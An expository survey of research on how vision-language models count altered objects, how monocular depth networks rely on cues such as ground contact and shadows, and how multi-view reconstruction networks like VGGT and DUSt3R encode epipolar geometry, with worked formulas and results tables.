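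This is the strongest evidence that a model can encode a count without using it, but the probe may have detected something other than legs. If the five-legged animals were made with the main test's two-step procedure, they had all gone through an extra edit, and a probe could learn to detect its traces. The model also did poorly on plain drawings of four or five rectangles, where no expectation could mislead it. It was right 65.5% of the time, compared with 99.4% for the probe. Part of the gap between encoding and use therefore has nothing to do with how many legs animals usually have.

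Another experiment in the same paper suggests that models differ in how much of an image they encode. Vo and colleagues gave two models examples of normal and five-legged animals and told them that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 10% to 61%, as would happen if its expectations had been outweighing good visual evidence. o4-mini gave the usual count in only 13% of its answers, down from 97%, but its accuracy rose only to 8%.

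Chen, Hu and Luo (2026), in *When Model Priors Conflict with Visual Evidence*, used the direction of the errors to correct them. They scored each possible answer with the picture and again without it, and subtracted part of the second score from the first:

corrected score = score with the picture − λ × score without the picture

The scores are logarithms of probabilities. Suppose "four" leads "five" by 0.5 with the picture of the five-legged dog and by 3 without it. With λ = 0.5, subtracting half of the lead without the picture gives 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, so the answer changes to "five". With a picture of an ordinary dog, "four" might lead by 6, and the same subtraction leaves it ahead by 4.5.

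A fixed λ can make right answers wrong on ordinary pictures, so their method chooses λ for each question and changes an answer only when the corrected scores clearly favour another. On 230 altered pictures, it corrected 21 of Qwen3-VL-32B's answers and made 3 right answers wrong, raising accuracy by 7.8 points. LLaVA-1.6-34B's accuracy rose by 7.0 points. Accuracy on ordinary pictures changed by less than half a point. Most errors remained, and the method needs a fixed list of possible answers.

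### Letting the model reason first

Many newer models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Alzahrani and colleagues turned this on for only four open models, with one run each, and gained about four points. Chen and colleagues compared two versions of Qwen3-VL, Instruct and Thinking, of which only the second reasons at length. This is their accuracy on altered pictures, over both kinds of question:

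| Size (parameters) | Instruct | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 36% | 53% |
| 4 billion | 43% | 51% |
| 8 billion | 44% | 52% |
| 32 billion | 51% | 58% |

The two versions also differ in training, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. Thinking models still scored about 92–95% on ordinary pictures, which leaves a gap of at least 35 points. Their written reasoning can repeat what is usual. When asked about a hand with six fingers, the smallest Thinking model listed the thumb and the index, middle, ring and little fingers, and answered wrong.

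In the tests by Vo and colleagues, accuracy rose with the length of reasoning to about 40%, then fell. The models chose how long to reason, so the fall may partly reflect longer reasoning on harder questions. Vo and colleagues later added GPT-5, which averaged 31%, with 85% on chess pieces and 5% on animals.

Alzahrani and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5 with reasoning off, so the scores don't show how well either model counts with reasoning on. The settings Chen and colleagues describe for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 don't show how much those models reasoned. These results don't establish how the strongest models of late 2026 perform with reasoning on.

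Examining the parts one by one seems to help more than reasoning in words. When o4-mini could zoom and crop, it did so on only 30% of questions, but it was right on 52% of those, compared with 25% overall. Some small models learn to mark the position of each item they count. One of them, Moondream-2B, was right on 74% of the altered animals, while the five commercial models averaged 2%. But it was right on none of the patterned grids and only 2% of the game boards.

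## What do networks rely on to judge depth from a single image?

A single photograph doesn't determine how far away things are, so a depth network has to rely on some regularity of scenes or cameras. Two of the candidate regularities are simple enough to write as formulas. From each formula, experimenters can work out what errors a network relying on that regularity should make, then check whether real networks make them.

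### Distance from size and distance from the ground

The first cue is apparent size. If an object's real height is known, then

distance = focal length × object height / image height

The focal length, in pixels, measures how strongly the camera magnifies. The second cue is the point where an object touches the ground:

distance = focal length × camera height / pixels below the horizon

*Why Far Looks Up* (2026) derives the relation between an object's distance and its height in the image, assuming a level camera and flat ground. Points farther along the ground appear closer to the horizon, so of two objects on the same floor, the farther one appears higher in the picture.

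Suppose a camera has a focal length of 720 pixels and sits 1.65 m above the road, and a car's tyres meet the road 40 pixels below the horizon. The car is then 720 × 1.65 / 40 = 29.7 m away. If the car is 1.5 m tall, it is 36.4 pixels tall in the image, and the size formula also gives 720 × 1.5 / 36.4 = 29.7 m.

Now the camera tilts up by 1 degree, which moves the image down by 12.6 pixels. The horizon moves down too, so a system that finds the horizon in each image still gets 29.7 m. A system that assumes the horizon is in its usual place counts 52.6 pixels and gets 22.6 m. The size cue is unaffected, because the car still covers 36.4 pixels. The error from an uncorrected tilt grows with distance:

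| True distance | Pixels below the horizon | Ground-contact estimate after an uncorrected 1-degree tilt |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 118.8 | 9.0 m |
| 29.7 m | 40 | 22.6 m |
| 60 m | 19.8 | 36.7 m |

The size cue gives the wrong depth when the assumed height is wrong. A system that mistakes a van 2 m tall for a car 1.5 m tall puts it at 22.3 m instead of 29.7 m. *GVDepth* (2024), which combines the two cues for ground vehicles, notes that typical object sizes depend heavily on the environment, while the ground cue depends on accurate and consistent camera calibration.

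A change of focal length makes both cues misleading. If the camera zooms in by a factor of two, the car's image height and its distance below the horizon in the image both double, so a system that still assumes a focal length of 720 pixels estimates every depth at half its true value.

Camera height affects only the ground cue. On a truck with the camera 2 m above the road, the same car's tyres appear 48.5 pixels below the horizon, and a system that assumes a height of 1.65 m estimates the car's distance as 24.5 m. *CHARM3R* (2025) similarly proves that, if predicted depth is a linear function of pixel position, object detectors trained at a single camera height underestimate depth when the camera is higher than in training and overestimate it when the camera is lower. Networks that output metres may also be biased towards a default camera height. *Every Camera Grows Up* (2026), a study of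 generated video, avoids using them to measure camera height because their estimates for extreme views skew towards human height.

Setting the two formulas equal cancels both the distance and the focal length:

object height / camera height = image height / pixels below the horizon

In the example, 36.4 / 40 × 1.65 m gives 1.5 m. A viewer can therefore work out the size of an unfamiliar object on the ground from the camera's height, or the camera's height from the object's size.

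### Cars pasted into road scenes

To find out which cue networks learn, van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?*, tested four convolutional networks on altered pictures from KITTI, a collection of road scenes filmed from a car. They cut out cars and other objects and pasted them into free spaces in other scenes. They then made each object look up to three times as far away in three ways:

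- Both its size and its position changed, as they would in a real photograph.
- Only its position changed, moving its base towards the horizon.
- Only its size changed, with its base staying in place.

When both position and size changed, three of the four networks estimated the relative distance well, and the fourth overestimated it. When only the position changed, all four could still estimate it roughly. When only the size changed, none of their distance estimates changed.

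Ignoring size is not necessarily a mistake. A car that shrinks in the image while its base stays in place could be a smaller car at the same distance, and that is the right interpretation if the road is flat and the camera is positioned as it was in training. In KITTI, the camera is fixed to the recording car and the roads are mostly flat, so the position of a car's base in the image is an excellent cue to its distance. The networks had learned to assume this setup, and the assumption would fail if the camera moved relative to the recording car.

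Van Dijk and de Croon therefore tested whether the networks adjust to the camera's tilt. In ordinary KITTI images, the horizon shifts by up to about 10 pixels as the car pitches. For MonoDepth, one of the four networks, the horizon implied by its depth map moved only 0.60 pixels on average for each pixel of true movement. Errors in measuring the true horizon might have lowered this figure, so they also cropped images at different heights to imitate a larger tilt of 2 to 3 degrees either way. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported that MonoDepth's figure in that test was 0.71.

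A network that followed the ground formula but registered only 60% of the tilt would put the car from the example at about 26.4 m, which is closer to the true distance than 22.6 m but still more than 3 m off. All four networks underestimated tilt. They also underestimated roll, the sideways lean of the camera, when the researchers cropped images at angles of up to 10 degrees.

### The shadow under the car

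The ground formula doesn't depend on what an object is, so a network that uses it could in principle judge the depth of objects absent from its training data. But when van Dijk and de Croon pasted a fridge and a dog into road scenes, MonoDepth's depth maps showed flat road where the objects were.

MonoDepth had trouble finding the object, and the object's lower edge mattered most. The network still detected a car after the researchers removed its interior, but when they also removed the bottom edge, it detected the car's sides as two separate thin objects. The researchers then varied the thickness and brightness of a shape's bottom edge on 60 backgrounds. A black edge at least 13 pixels thick brought the average estimated distance to within 10% of the estimate for a realistic object. A white edge did not, although it contrasted with the road about as strongly.

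MonoDepth probably missed the fridge and the dog because it relies on the shadow under a car, which is almost always present in KITTI. When the researchers added a dark shadow under each, MonoDepth detected both, though it included the fridge only up to the gap between its doors. The shadow is a shortcut, since an obstacle doesn't need to have one. Colour mattered little, as MonoDepth's average relative error (the error's size divided by the true distance) was 12.4% on ordinary images and 13.0% in greyscale. The error rose to 24.4% when each object became a flat patch in the average colour of its class.

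Van Dijk and de Croon did not determine why the networks learned these habits. They suggested that the training images varied too little, or that convolutional networks handle changes in position more easily than changes in size.

*How Do Vision Transformers See Depth in Single Images?* repeated the tests with DPT, a transformer-based depth network. DPT still relied on ground contact, but less than MonoDepth did. Apparent size made its estimates more accurate, although changing the size alone was still not enough. DPT also corrected for tilt better and detected the fridge without a shadow. Before training on KITTI, it had trained on a large mixture of datasets from different cameras, so the comparison can't show whether the architecture or the training images caused these differences.

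### The same cues in vision-language models

Vision-language models also use position and size, but more crudely. Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, asked 11 models which of two objects was closer. In some pictures, the closer object was larger and lower in the image. In others, one of these cues pointed to the wrong object.

Apparent size is a poor guide to depth unless the object's real size is known. With the camera from the example, a mug 10 cm tall that covers 60 pixels is 1.2 m away, while a sofa 80 cm tall that covers 160 pixels is 3.6 m away. Position in the image is also unreliable when objects are at different heights, as when a lamp hanging close to the camera appears above a rug at the far end of a room.

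These are the percentages of correct answers for four of the models, on rendered scenes and on photographs with depth measured by a sensor. Guessing gives 50%.

| Model | Rendered, cues agree | Rendered, size misleads | Rendered, position misleads | Photographs, cues agree | Photographs, size misleads | Photographs, position misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 94% | 50% | 43% | 89% | 78% | 75% |
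| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97% | 35% | 45% | 89% | 76% | 69% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 99% | 42% | 7% | 86% | 53% | 47% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 95% | 33% | 47% | 87% | 64% | 53% |

Position had the stronger effect in eight of the 11 models, and it is also the better cue in ordinary photographs. The lower object was closer in 76.3% of pairs that differed clearly in position, while the larger object was closer in 58.1% of pairs that differed clearly in size. This is consistent with models learning cues in proportion to how well they predict the answer, but Zou and Marttinen note that it does not establish the cause. The losses on photographs were probably smaller because the conflicts between cues were milder, since the researchers had to select them from existing pictures.

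The models encoded depth information that they didn't use in their answers. The researchers trained a probe on pictures in which neither cue predicted the answer, then tested it on rendered pictures where position suggested the wrong answer. The probe read the right order from Qwen3-VL-8B's representation of the two objects in 99.0% of cases, while the model answered correctly in 42.8%. On photographs, the probe's accuracy fell from 82.6% to 40.3% when a grey image replaced the real one, so it wasn't relying only on which kinds of object are usually closer.

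Zou and Marttinen then tried to make the models use the order they encode, by altering the representations of the two objects to strengthen whichever order the probe found. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on the rendered pictures rose from 43% to 71% when position was a misleading cue, and from 50% to 91% when size was. The method did little for InternVL3-38B, and it lowered Gemma-4-31B's accuracy on the difficult photographs.

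Van Dijk and de Croon found that the networks they tested used the point where an object meets the ground. Newer commercial models seem to use the middle of the object's image instead. *CueClash* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.5 on questions such as whether one object stands between two others. A rule based on the points under the objects would have been right on 92.5% of the medium-difficulty questions, because points that line up on the ground also line up in the picture. The models gave this cue almost no weight and relied on whether the centres of the visible regions lined up. The points under the objects are hidden, so a model would have to estimate them, which is harder than locating the middle of a visible region.

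### Changing one thing at a time

Pasting cars into road scenes tests a few cues. *Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations*, by Nugent, Wu and colleagues, tests a much wider range of changes. Its benchmark, PDE, was released from Princeton University in July 2025 and uses Infinigen, a program that generates realistic 3D scenes from code. The researchers made 38 scenes, each with a chair, desk, cabinet, fish or cactus as its main object. They changed one thing at a time, such as the lamps, the materials or the camera, to make 13,693 variations, and ran nine depth models on them.

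For each image, they computed the average relative error over the object's pixels. Let e₀ be the error on the original scene, e₁ to eN the errors on its N variations, and sᵢ the relative difference between the model's output for variation i and its output for the original. The three measures are

average error μ = (e₀ + e₁ + … + eN) / (N + 1)

accuracy instability = [(e₀ − μ)² + … + (eN − μ)²] / N

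self-inconsistency = [s₁² + … + sN²] / N

A model with a 2% error on every variation has zero instability, even if its depth map is wrong in a different way each time. Self-inconsistency detects these differences, but it is meaningful only for changes that should leave the object's depth map the same except for rotation or scaling.

These are some of the results, averaged over the models. The last column covers only the five models to which self-inconsistency applies. The paper's tables give no units, but the errors are plausible only as percentages.

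| Change | Average error | Instability | Self-inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly zoom | 1.94 | 0.55 | – |
| Camera roll | 2.06 | 0.42 | 2.42 |
| Deformed object | 1.68 | 0.40 | – |
| New materials throughout the scene | 1.71 | 0.37 | 2.04 |
| Camera turned sideways or up and down | 1.72 | 0.35 | – |
| Object behind thin bars | 1.97 | 0.35 | – |
| Lighting | 1.72 | 0.18 | 1.44 |
| Object resized | 1.72 | 0.18 | 1.12 |

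In a dolly zoom, the camera moves back and zooms in (or the reverse) so that the object stays about the same size in the picture. Models showed three times as much instability under a dolly zoom as under a change in lighting. Average errors differed far less, and were the same for changes in lighting as for turning the camera. The models' errors therefore varied less from one lamp to the next, but the models were not especially accurate under changed light.

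Deformed objects had the lowest average error in the table but high instability. Some of the instability is probably because a twisted cabinet is harder to measure than an ordinary one, so even a good model would make larger errors on some versions. Reliance on familiar shapes can also contribute. When the researchers put a bump on a desk, UniDepthV2 predicted a flat surface, while Depth Pro showed the bump but got its size slightly wrong.

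Depth Pro had the lowest average error of the nine models (1.24) but was slightly less stable than UniDepthV2 (0.30 against 0.27). The gap was wider for camera roll. As the camera rolled further, Depth Pro's depth map of one fish became so distorted that it showed the fish's middle, rather than its head, as closest to the camera.

### Why the camera matters more than the lamp

The formulas for distance include focal length and the position of the horizon, but not lighting. That explains why a network needs information about the camera, but it can't fully explain the PDE results, because the scoring removes errors in overall distance. Before computing an object's error, Nugent and colleagues rescaled the model's output to best fit that object's true depths. A car placed at 22.6 m instead of 29.7 m would get a perfect score if its shape were right. The remaining errors are distortions of shape,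 which the paper describes as warping.

The training images are a plausible explanation for these results. People photograph rooms in daylight and lamplight, with shadows falling in every direction, so a network whose depth map changed with the light would make many errors in training. Most photographs are close to level, so a network that handles a strong roll badly makes few extra errors on them. A dolly zoom shows a familiar object at a familiar size but with unfamiliar perspective, because objects look flatter from farther away. Nugent and colleagues did not test this explanation. Testing it would require training the same network on images with more varied camera angles and focal lengths.

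Camera changes may also score worse because many of them change the true depth map and can make the task harder, while moving a lamp doesn't change any distances. Camera roll is the best check on this because it only rotates the object's depth map. Its self-inconsistency was still much higher than lighting's (2.42 against 1.44), so a harder task can't be the whole explanation.

The comparison also depends on how large the researchers made each change, since rolling the camera and adding a lamp can't be measured in a common unit. They kept changes small when the true depth changed but allowed drastic ones when it didn't, so the low instability under lighting is unlikely to result from the lighting changes being too small.

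All the scenes are rendered, and none of the models trained on Infinigen. Because the original scenes are rendered too, their unfamiliar look alone can't explain why one change hurt more than another. But the results don't show how accurate the models are with headlights on a wet road at night, which are much harder to simulate than a new lamp in a room. Chairs and desks also have outlines and legs that reveal their shape under any lamp, so light direction matters much less for them than for images like the shaded discs.

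### Flat surfaces painted to look deep

Street artists paint holes and staircases on pavements that look three-dimensional from one spot, so the pictures contain cues to depth without the depth itself. Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2025) collected 468 photographs of such illusions for *The 3D Mirage*, about 80% of them outdoors. They marked the painted surfaces by hand, leaving out any real objects on top. They then cropped each photograph in four ways to remove some or all of the surroundings, which gave 1,872 pairs of a full picture and a crop.

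They had no true depths for these scenes, so they measured how much the predicted surface bends. For three neighbouring pixels with predicted values d₁, d₂ and d₃, the second difference is

d₁ − 2d₂ + d₃

This is zero when the values change at a constant rate. The researchers rescaled the predictions within each painted region to a common range and added up the largest 10% of the second differences. Their false-depth score combines these sums over the full pictures and the crops. A second score measures how much the bending differs between the full picture and the crop. These are some of the results:

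| Model | False-depth score | Difference between full picture and crop (× 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| DepthFM | 2,083 | 10.1 |
| Marigold | 1,427 | 4.7 |
| Depth Anything V2 Large | 995 | 1.5 |
| Depth Pro | 649 | 1.6 |
| ZoeDepth | 589 | 1.5 |
| Depth Anything Large | 495 | 0.6 |

The scores are better for showing that the illusion has an effect than for ranking models. The control, an edited picture of the same kind of scene without an illusion, scored only about 54, and at most 65 with added noise, compared with 861 for the illusion. The scores are less suited to ranking models because some models output distance and others output its inverse. By the ground formula, the inverse of the distance to a flat road changes at a constant rate from pixel to pixel, but the distance itself does not. A perfect depth map of a flat road could therefore score worse in one form than in the other.

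Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the models' learned expectations override the geometry. This is convincing when the full picture shows that the surface is flat, as in one road scene where Depth Anything V2 predicted a flat road from the whole picture but obstacles from the crop. But a tight crop may contain no evidence that the surface is flat, and "hole" could then be the most likely answer, since most things that look like holes are holes. A second view would often resolve the ambiguity, because painted edges shift between views as marks on a flat surface do.

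The researchers also retrained Depth Anything V2 Large to predict the painted surfaces as flat while keeping its original output elsewhere. They changed about 4 million parameters, training on 421 of the scenes and testing on 47. The false-depth score fell by 94%, to 59. On a separate collection of illusions with measured depth, the share of pixels with a small relative error rose from 92.9% to 99.5%.

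A network can also get a low false-depth score by predicting that everything is flat. When the researchers retrained the image-processing part of the network without the safeguards, its score was even lower, at 28, but it picked the closer of two points in ordinary photographs only 58.5% of the time, against 96.1% for the full method. They did not test the retrained network on real potholes, kerbs or speed bumps, so it is unclear whether the network has learned to tell a painted hole from a real one or has become more likely to predict a flat surface.

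### Explaining the failures that remain

Depth networks now fail fairly rarely on ordinary indoor photographs. In *Plausible Is Not Proven*, Ali, Rayyan and colleagues (2026) examined where these failures occur and whether the usual explanations for them are right. They counted a pixel as a failure if its predicted depth was off by more than a factor of 1.25 after they fitted each depth map to the sensor's measurements. Depth Anything V2 Small failed on 2.7% of pixels in NYU Depth V2, a standard set of indoor scenes. The failing pixels formed 6,325 connected regions in 654 test images.

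A small statistical model then labelled each region with a likely cause, based on measurements such as contrast and nearby jumps in depth. The 468 regions labelled "textureless" contained 65.2% of the pixels in failing regions, while the 3,015 labelled "boundary", along the edges of objects, contained 8.6%. For all eight depth models in the study, textureless regions had the largest share of failing pixels on both NYU and DIODE, a second set of indoor scenes.

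It would be natural to conclude that depth networks fail mainly on blank walls, where there is little detail to go on. Ali and colleagues tested that explanation and found little support for it:

- The textureless label matched annotations of walls and ceilings hardly better than chance. The annotations are a rough stand-in for textureless surfaces, since a wall can have a bookcase or a poster on it.
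- Walls and ceilings failed 0.44 times as often as other annotated pixels.
- Adding texture to textureless regions did not reliably reduce the error.
- Giving walls and ceilings more weight in training made the errors there slightly worse or left them unchanged.

The strongest evidence for the "textureless" label came from human raters. Five people judged the causes of failure in 300 regions without seeing the labels. For regions the statistical model labelled "textureless", their combined judgement agreed half the time, compared with the 23% expected by chance. Agreement on the other labels was not clearly better than chance. But the raters often disagreed with one another, and three of them had co-written the paper.

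The boundary label agreed best with annotations, but most boundary failures disappeared when the researchers allowed an error of two pixels in the edge's position. Many of these failures may therefore come from slight misalignments between the image and the depth sensor, not from errors about the scene. Giving boundaries more weight in training reduced boundary error on the training images but increased it on new images.

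The evidence is stronger for reflections as a cause of error. In rendered scenes, removing highlights and reflections reduced the error more in regions that had contained more of them. The label for reflections didn't capture this effect because it relied partly on gaps in the sensor's readings, and rendered scenes have no such gaps.

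## Do 3D reconstruction networks learn the geometry of multiple views?

A network that estimates depth from one photograph has to rely on regularities such as the usual height of the camera. Two photographs of a static scene taken from different places obey a geometric law, whatever objects the scene contains. Hand-built reconstruction methods apply this law explicitly, but nobody wrote it into the networks that compete with them. A network that has learned the law should stay accurate when the furniture, materials and lighting change, while one that has learned only what rooms and streets usually look like should become less accurate.

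### The epipolar constraint

Suppose two cameras photograph the same point. Let X₁ be its position measured from the first camera and X₂ its position measured from the second. If R is the rotation between the cameras and t the shift, then

X₂ = R X₁ + t

Taking the cross product of both sides with t removes the last term, because t × t = 0, and leaves t × X₂ = t × R X₁. The left side is perpendicular to X₂, so the dot product of X₂ with the right side is zero. A camera records only the direction to a point, not the distance, so each position can be scaled until its third entry is 1. This gives the image coordinates x₁ and x₂, and the epipolar constraint:

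x₂ᵀ E x₁ = 0, with E = [t]ₓ R

[t]ₓ is the matrix that computes a cross product with t. Geometrically, the two lines of sight and the line between the cameras lie in one plane.

Take two cameras that point the same way and are one unit apart, so that R changes nothing and t = (1, 0, 0). The rows of E are then (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, −1) and (0, 1, 0). For the point x₁ = (0, 0.1, 1) in the first image, E x₁ = (0, −1, 0.1). Here are two candidates for its match in the second image:

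- (0.2, 0.1, 1) gives −0.1 + 0.1 = 0, so it can be the match.
- (0.2, 0.15, 1) gives −0.15 + 0.1 = −0.05, so it can't be.

For parallel cameras, the constraint means that a match lies in the same row of the image. Stereo programs use this to shorten the search, and Bobick's lecture slides in *Motion and Optic Flow* show a patch compared only with patches along the same row. The position within the row gives the depth, so a sideways shift of 0.2 puts the point 1/0.2 = 5 units away, and a shift of 0.1 puts it 10 units away. Both shifts satisfy the constraint, so a program still has to compare how the patches look to find the match.

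Images come in pixels, which depend on the focal length and the image centre. If the matrices K₁ and K₂ hold these values for the two cameras, the constraint in pixel coordinates uses the fundamental matrix

F = K₂⁻ᵀ E K₁⁻¹

*On Geometric Understanding and Learned Data Priors in VGGT* (Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) omits the inverses from this formula, but pixel coordinates require them.

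The Sampson error measures how badly a pair of points violates the constraint by approximating how far the two points would have to move to satisfy it. With a focal length of 500 pixels, the second candidate above is 25 rows off. The smallest correction moves each point by 12.5 rows, for a combined distance of √(12.5² + 12.5²) = 17.7 pixels. Bratulić and colleagues regard errors below one or two pixels as good.

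The fundamental matrix F does not depend on the objects in the scene, but matching patches across views depends on their appearance. A system can therefore apply the epipolar constraint perfectly and still fail because it matched the wrong patches.

### The hand-built pipeline

Structure from motion recovers camera positions and 3D points from a set of photographs. COLMAP, a widely used program for this, follows steps like these:

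1. SIFT, a hand-built detector, finds distinctive spots in each photograph and describes the pattern of brightness around them. The program pairs spots with similar descriptions.
2. Each pair gives one linear equation in the nine entries of F. Multiplying F by a constant makes no difference, so eight pairs are enough to solve for it, which is why the method is called the eight-point algorithm.
3. Some pairs are wrong, so a procedure called RANSAC repeatedly draws a few pairs at random, computes F from them and counts how many other pairs agree. If half the pairs are right, eight random ones are all right once in 256 draws, and about 1,200 draws give a 99% chance of at least one clean set.
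4. Bundle adjustment shifts all the cameras and points together to minimise the distance between where each point should appear in the photographs and where it does.

*Global Structure-from-Motion Meets Feedforward Reconstruction* (Pan, Schönberger and Pollefeys, 2026) lists conditions in which such pipelines struggle. On a blank wall, SIFT finds too little to match. Two views alone don't determine the distance between the cameras, so the photographs have to overlap in threes to fix a common scale. If the camera only rotates, t and E are both zero, so every pair of points satisfies the constraint. Buildings with identical façades produce matches that look right but belong to different walls.

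These failures come from texture, camera movement and repetition. Whether the objects are common or rare makes no difference to them.

### From photographs straight to shape

DUSt3R, a transformer network from 2024, replaced the whole sequence of reconstruction steps with one computation. It takes two photographs and outputs a 3D position for every pixel in both, measured from the first camera. For more than two photographs, a separate step has to align the results from different pairs.

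VGGT (Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer, 2025) takes from one to hundreds of photographs. It starts from DINOv2's features, then alternates 24 times between attention within each image and attention across all of them. Its outputs include camera positions, focal lengths, depth maps and the paths of points from view to view. Depth Anything 3 (2025), from ByteDance, uses a single plain transformer to predict depth and a ray for each pixel. *Depth Anything 3* reports camera positions 35.7% more accurate than VGGT's, on average, and shapes 23.6% more accurate.

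Pan and colleagues note that training data for networks like these typically combine rendered scenes with 3D models that classical methods computed from photographs. The networks therefore learn partly from scenes on which those methods succeeded.

Engineers can also train a network directly on the epipolar constraint. *A Light Touch Approach to Teaching Transformers Multi-view Geometry* (2022) describes a training penalty for attending to places off the epipolar line, the line in the second image where the match for a point in the first must lie. After training, the network's attention followed these lines in new pairs of images, even though it no longer received camera information. VGGT was trained without this penalty, so any use it makes of the constraint came from learning to predict cameras and shapes.

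### Looking for F inside VGGT

Bratulić and colleagues rendered 3D models of everyday objects such as chairs, bottles and caps, so they knew the exact camera parameters and matching points for every pair of images. They used seven focal lengths and four camera arrangements, in which the two viewpoints differed by anything from a small sideways shift to 120 degrees.

VGGT keeps an extra set of numbers for each image, called the camera token, and computes the camera's position from it at the end. The researchers then trained a probe, a separate small network, at each of the 24 layers to read F from the camera tokens, using the Sampson error on true matches as the training loss. They tested the probes on new objects, including fully symmetrical ones and ones from categories absent from the probes' training.

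The error fell sharply around layers 12 to 14 and shrank further towards the last layer. A true fundamental matrix has three singular values, which measure how much it stretches space in different directions, and the smallest must be zero because all epipolar lines in an image meet at one point. In the matrices recovered by the probes, the smallest was about 0.00025 times the largest, although nothing in the probes' training required this.

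The researchers then tested whether attention heads match patches between images. For each patch of one image, they found the patch of the other image to which a head gave the most weight, and checked whether both showed the same part of the object. Each image has 1,369 patches, so a random choice would almost never be right. Several heads in layers 10 to 16 matched patches well, starting a few layers before F became readable.

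Depth Anything 3 also matches patches in its middle layers. Its small, large and giant versions all did so, on the rendered objects and on two standard collections of real scenes. In larger versions, matching began at a later layer.

VGGT's early layers mostly match patches that show the same kind of part, even if they don't show the same point. An early layer may therefore match the leg of one chair to the leg of another, which a reconstruction must not do. This looser matching weakened as the matching of identical points improved.

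### What the probes leave open

Bratulić and colleagues chose the fundamental matrix, F, because VGGT was not trained to predict it. But VGGT learned to output each camera's position, direction and focal length, and F follows from these by the formula above. A network that estimated the cameras by recognising a familiar kind of room would therefore also contain the information a probe needs to compute F. The near-zero singular value adds little evidence, because any accurate estimate of F has one.

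The probes therefore show where accurate camera information appears in the network and that it is available for unfamiliar objects, but not how VGGT obtained it. A probe can also compute some of this information itself, but that is less of a concern here because the same kind of probe failed on the early layers.

Evidence about the method has to come from changing the network. In an attention knockout, researchers set chosen attention weights to zero while the network runs and measure the damage. Bratulić and colleagues did this to the heads that matched points best, in four ways:

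| What they set to zero | Damage to the estimate of F |
|---|---|
| Everything the chosen heads attend to | Greatest |
| A patch's attention to the whole of the other image | Large |
| Its attention to a block of 5 × 5 patches around the true match | Smaller but clear |
| Its attention to the true match alone | Smallest, and slight for some heads |

Removing randomly chosen heads in early or late layers had no significant effect, but removing two good matching heads in a single middle layer did measurable harm. The effect in the last row may be weak because the network can use the patches next to the true match instead.

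The broad knockouts can't prove that matching is what matters, because the same heads may do other work, though the narrower knockouts make that explanation less likely. A separate experiment in *RegimeVGGT* (2026) instead shuffled the patch information that heads use to decide where to attend. Layers 11 to 18 attended sharply to matching patches, and shuffling there measurably changed the output, most strongly near layer 15 for the cameras and layer 14 for depth. Both kinds of disruption point to the same part of the network.

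### How DUSt3R lines up two views

The classical method matches points across views and requires all the matches to agree on one camera movement. In *Understanding Multi-View Transformers*, Stary, Gaubil and colleagues (2025) looked for both parts in a version of DUSt3R. They trained probes on rendered indoor scenes to read 3D positions from each layer, and limited each probe to a single patch so that it could not compute the camera's movement itself.

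DUSt3R first processes each photograph separately, and at the end of this stage the probes already recovered a good shape for the first view. The network had apparently estimated depth from one image before using the second. In the following layers, the second view's patches moved into place:

- Attention between the images pulled patches visible in both views towards their matches, which distorted the second view's shape.
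- Attention within the second image then moved the remaining patches to restore the shape.

To measure distortion separately from position, the researchers first aligned each estimate with the true shape as closely as a rigid movement allowed. Attention within each image lowered the remaining error by 94% of its starting value, while attention between images raised it by 11%.

The probes showed the correct rotation after one block of layers for an easy pair of photographs, but only after several blocks for two views of similar chairs from opposite sides. Some attention heads matched points between images here too. For the best head in each layer, the share of correct matches, meaning those within 16 pixels, rose from 40% to over 60% within six blocks.

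Stary and colleagues found no sign that DUSt3R computes a single camera movement and applies it to all patches. Four heads attended to the same few patches whatever the query, so those patches could plausibly have stored such a movement, but switching this attention off did not affect the camera estimate. The network might store the movement elsewhere. If it doesn't store one at all, the second view's shape depends on the step that repairs it, which learned from the shapes of the training scenes. A classical pipeline also uses matches, but it rejects any that disagree with the common movement. DUSt3R would not guarantee that its result fits a single camera movement.

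### Hidden patches, coloured lamps and identical bottles

Bratulić and colleagues also tested VGGT on changes that leave the constraint intact but make matching harder. In one test, they covered parts of one image with white squares of 3 × 3 patches, and about half of the heads still matched the patch in the middle. VGGT's Sampson error rose only slightly, while the error rose clearly for SIFT and for SuperGlue, a learned program for matching points.

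The comparison makes the competing methods look somewhat worse than they would in practice. According to the paper, the eight-point algorithm used all the matches from SIFT and SuperGlue in this test, without the RANSAC step that would normally discard bad ones. SIFT also does badly on rendered objects with large areas of plain colour, as Bratulić and colleagues acknowledge.

The heads that still matched a hidden patch must have inferred its position from the rest of the image. On a smooth object the inferred position is probably close to correct, since the hidden part lies between visible neighbours. Bratulić and colleagues nevertheless call this behaviour undesirable, because reconstruction should recover the scene, not generate it. If the white square had covered the edge of a table, an invented match could put the edge in the wrong place.

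They also varied the lighting, making it darker, brighter, coloured or directly overhead. They counted a result as a failure if the Sampson error was above 10 pixels or the output was invalid. VGGT's error hardly changed and it seldom failed, while SuperGlue with RANSAC failed often. The researchers attribute VGGT's success partly to the altered colours in its training images.

VGGT failed more often under overhead, neon and rainbow light, but mostly when only one of the two images had the new lighting. It worked well when both did. The main difficulty is therefore that the same patch looks different in the two views, not that the light is unfamiliar. Any method that matches by appearance has this problem.

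Several copies of a symmetrical object, such as a bottle, arranged in a circle are harder still, because each one matches all the others. When light from one side cast shadows that broke the symmetry, VGGT recovered the geometry and the classical methods did not. With symmetrical lighting, every method failed, because the images don't contain enough information to determine the geometry. The shadows would become misleading if the lamp moved between the two photographs, but the paper doesn't test this case.

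VGGT was also stable when the focal length ranged from 24 mm to 100 mm, or a field of view from about 74 to 20 degrees. The classical methods often failed when the viewpoints were 90 to 120 degrees apart. For nearly parallel cameras, the classical methods had a lower median error than VGGT when they worked.

### Accuracy against the hand-built pipeline

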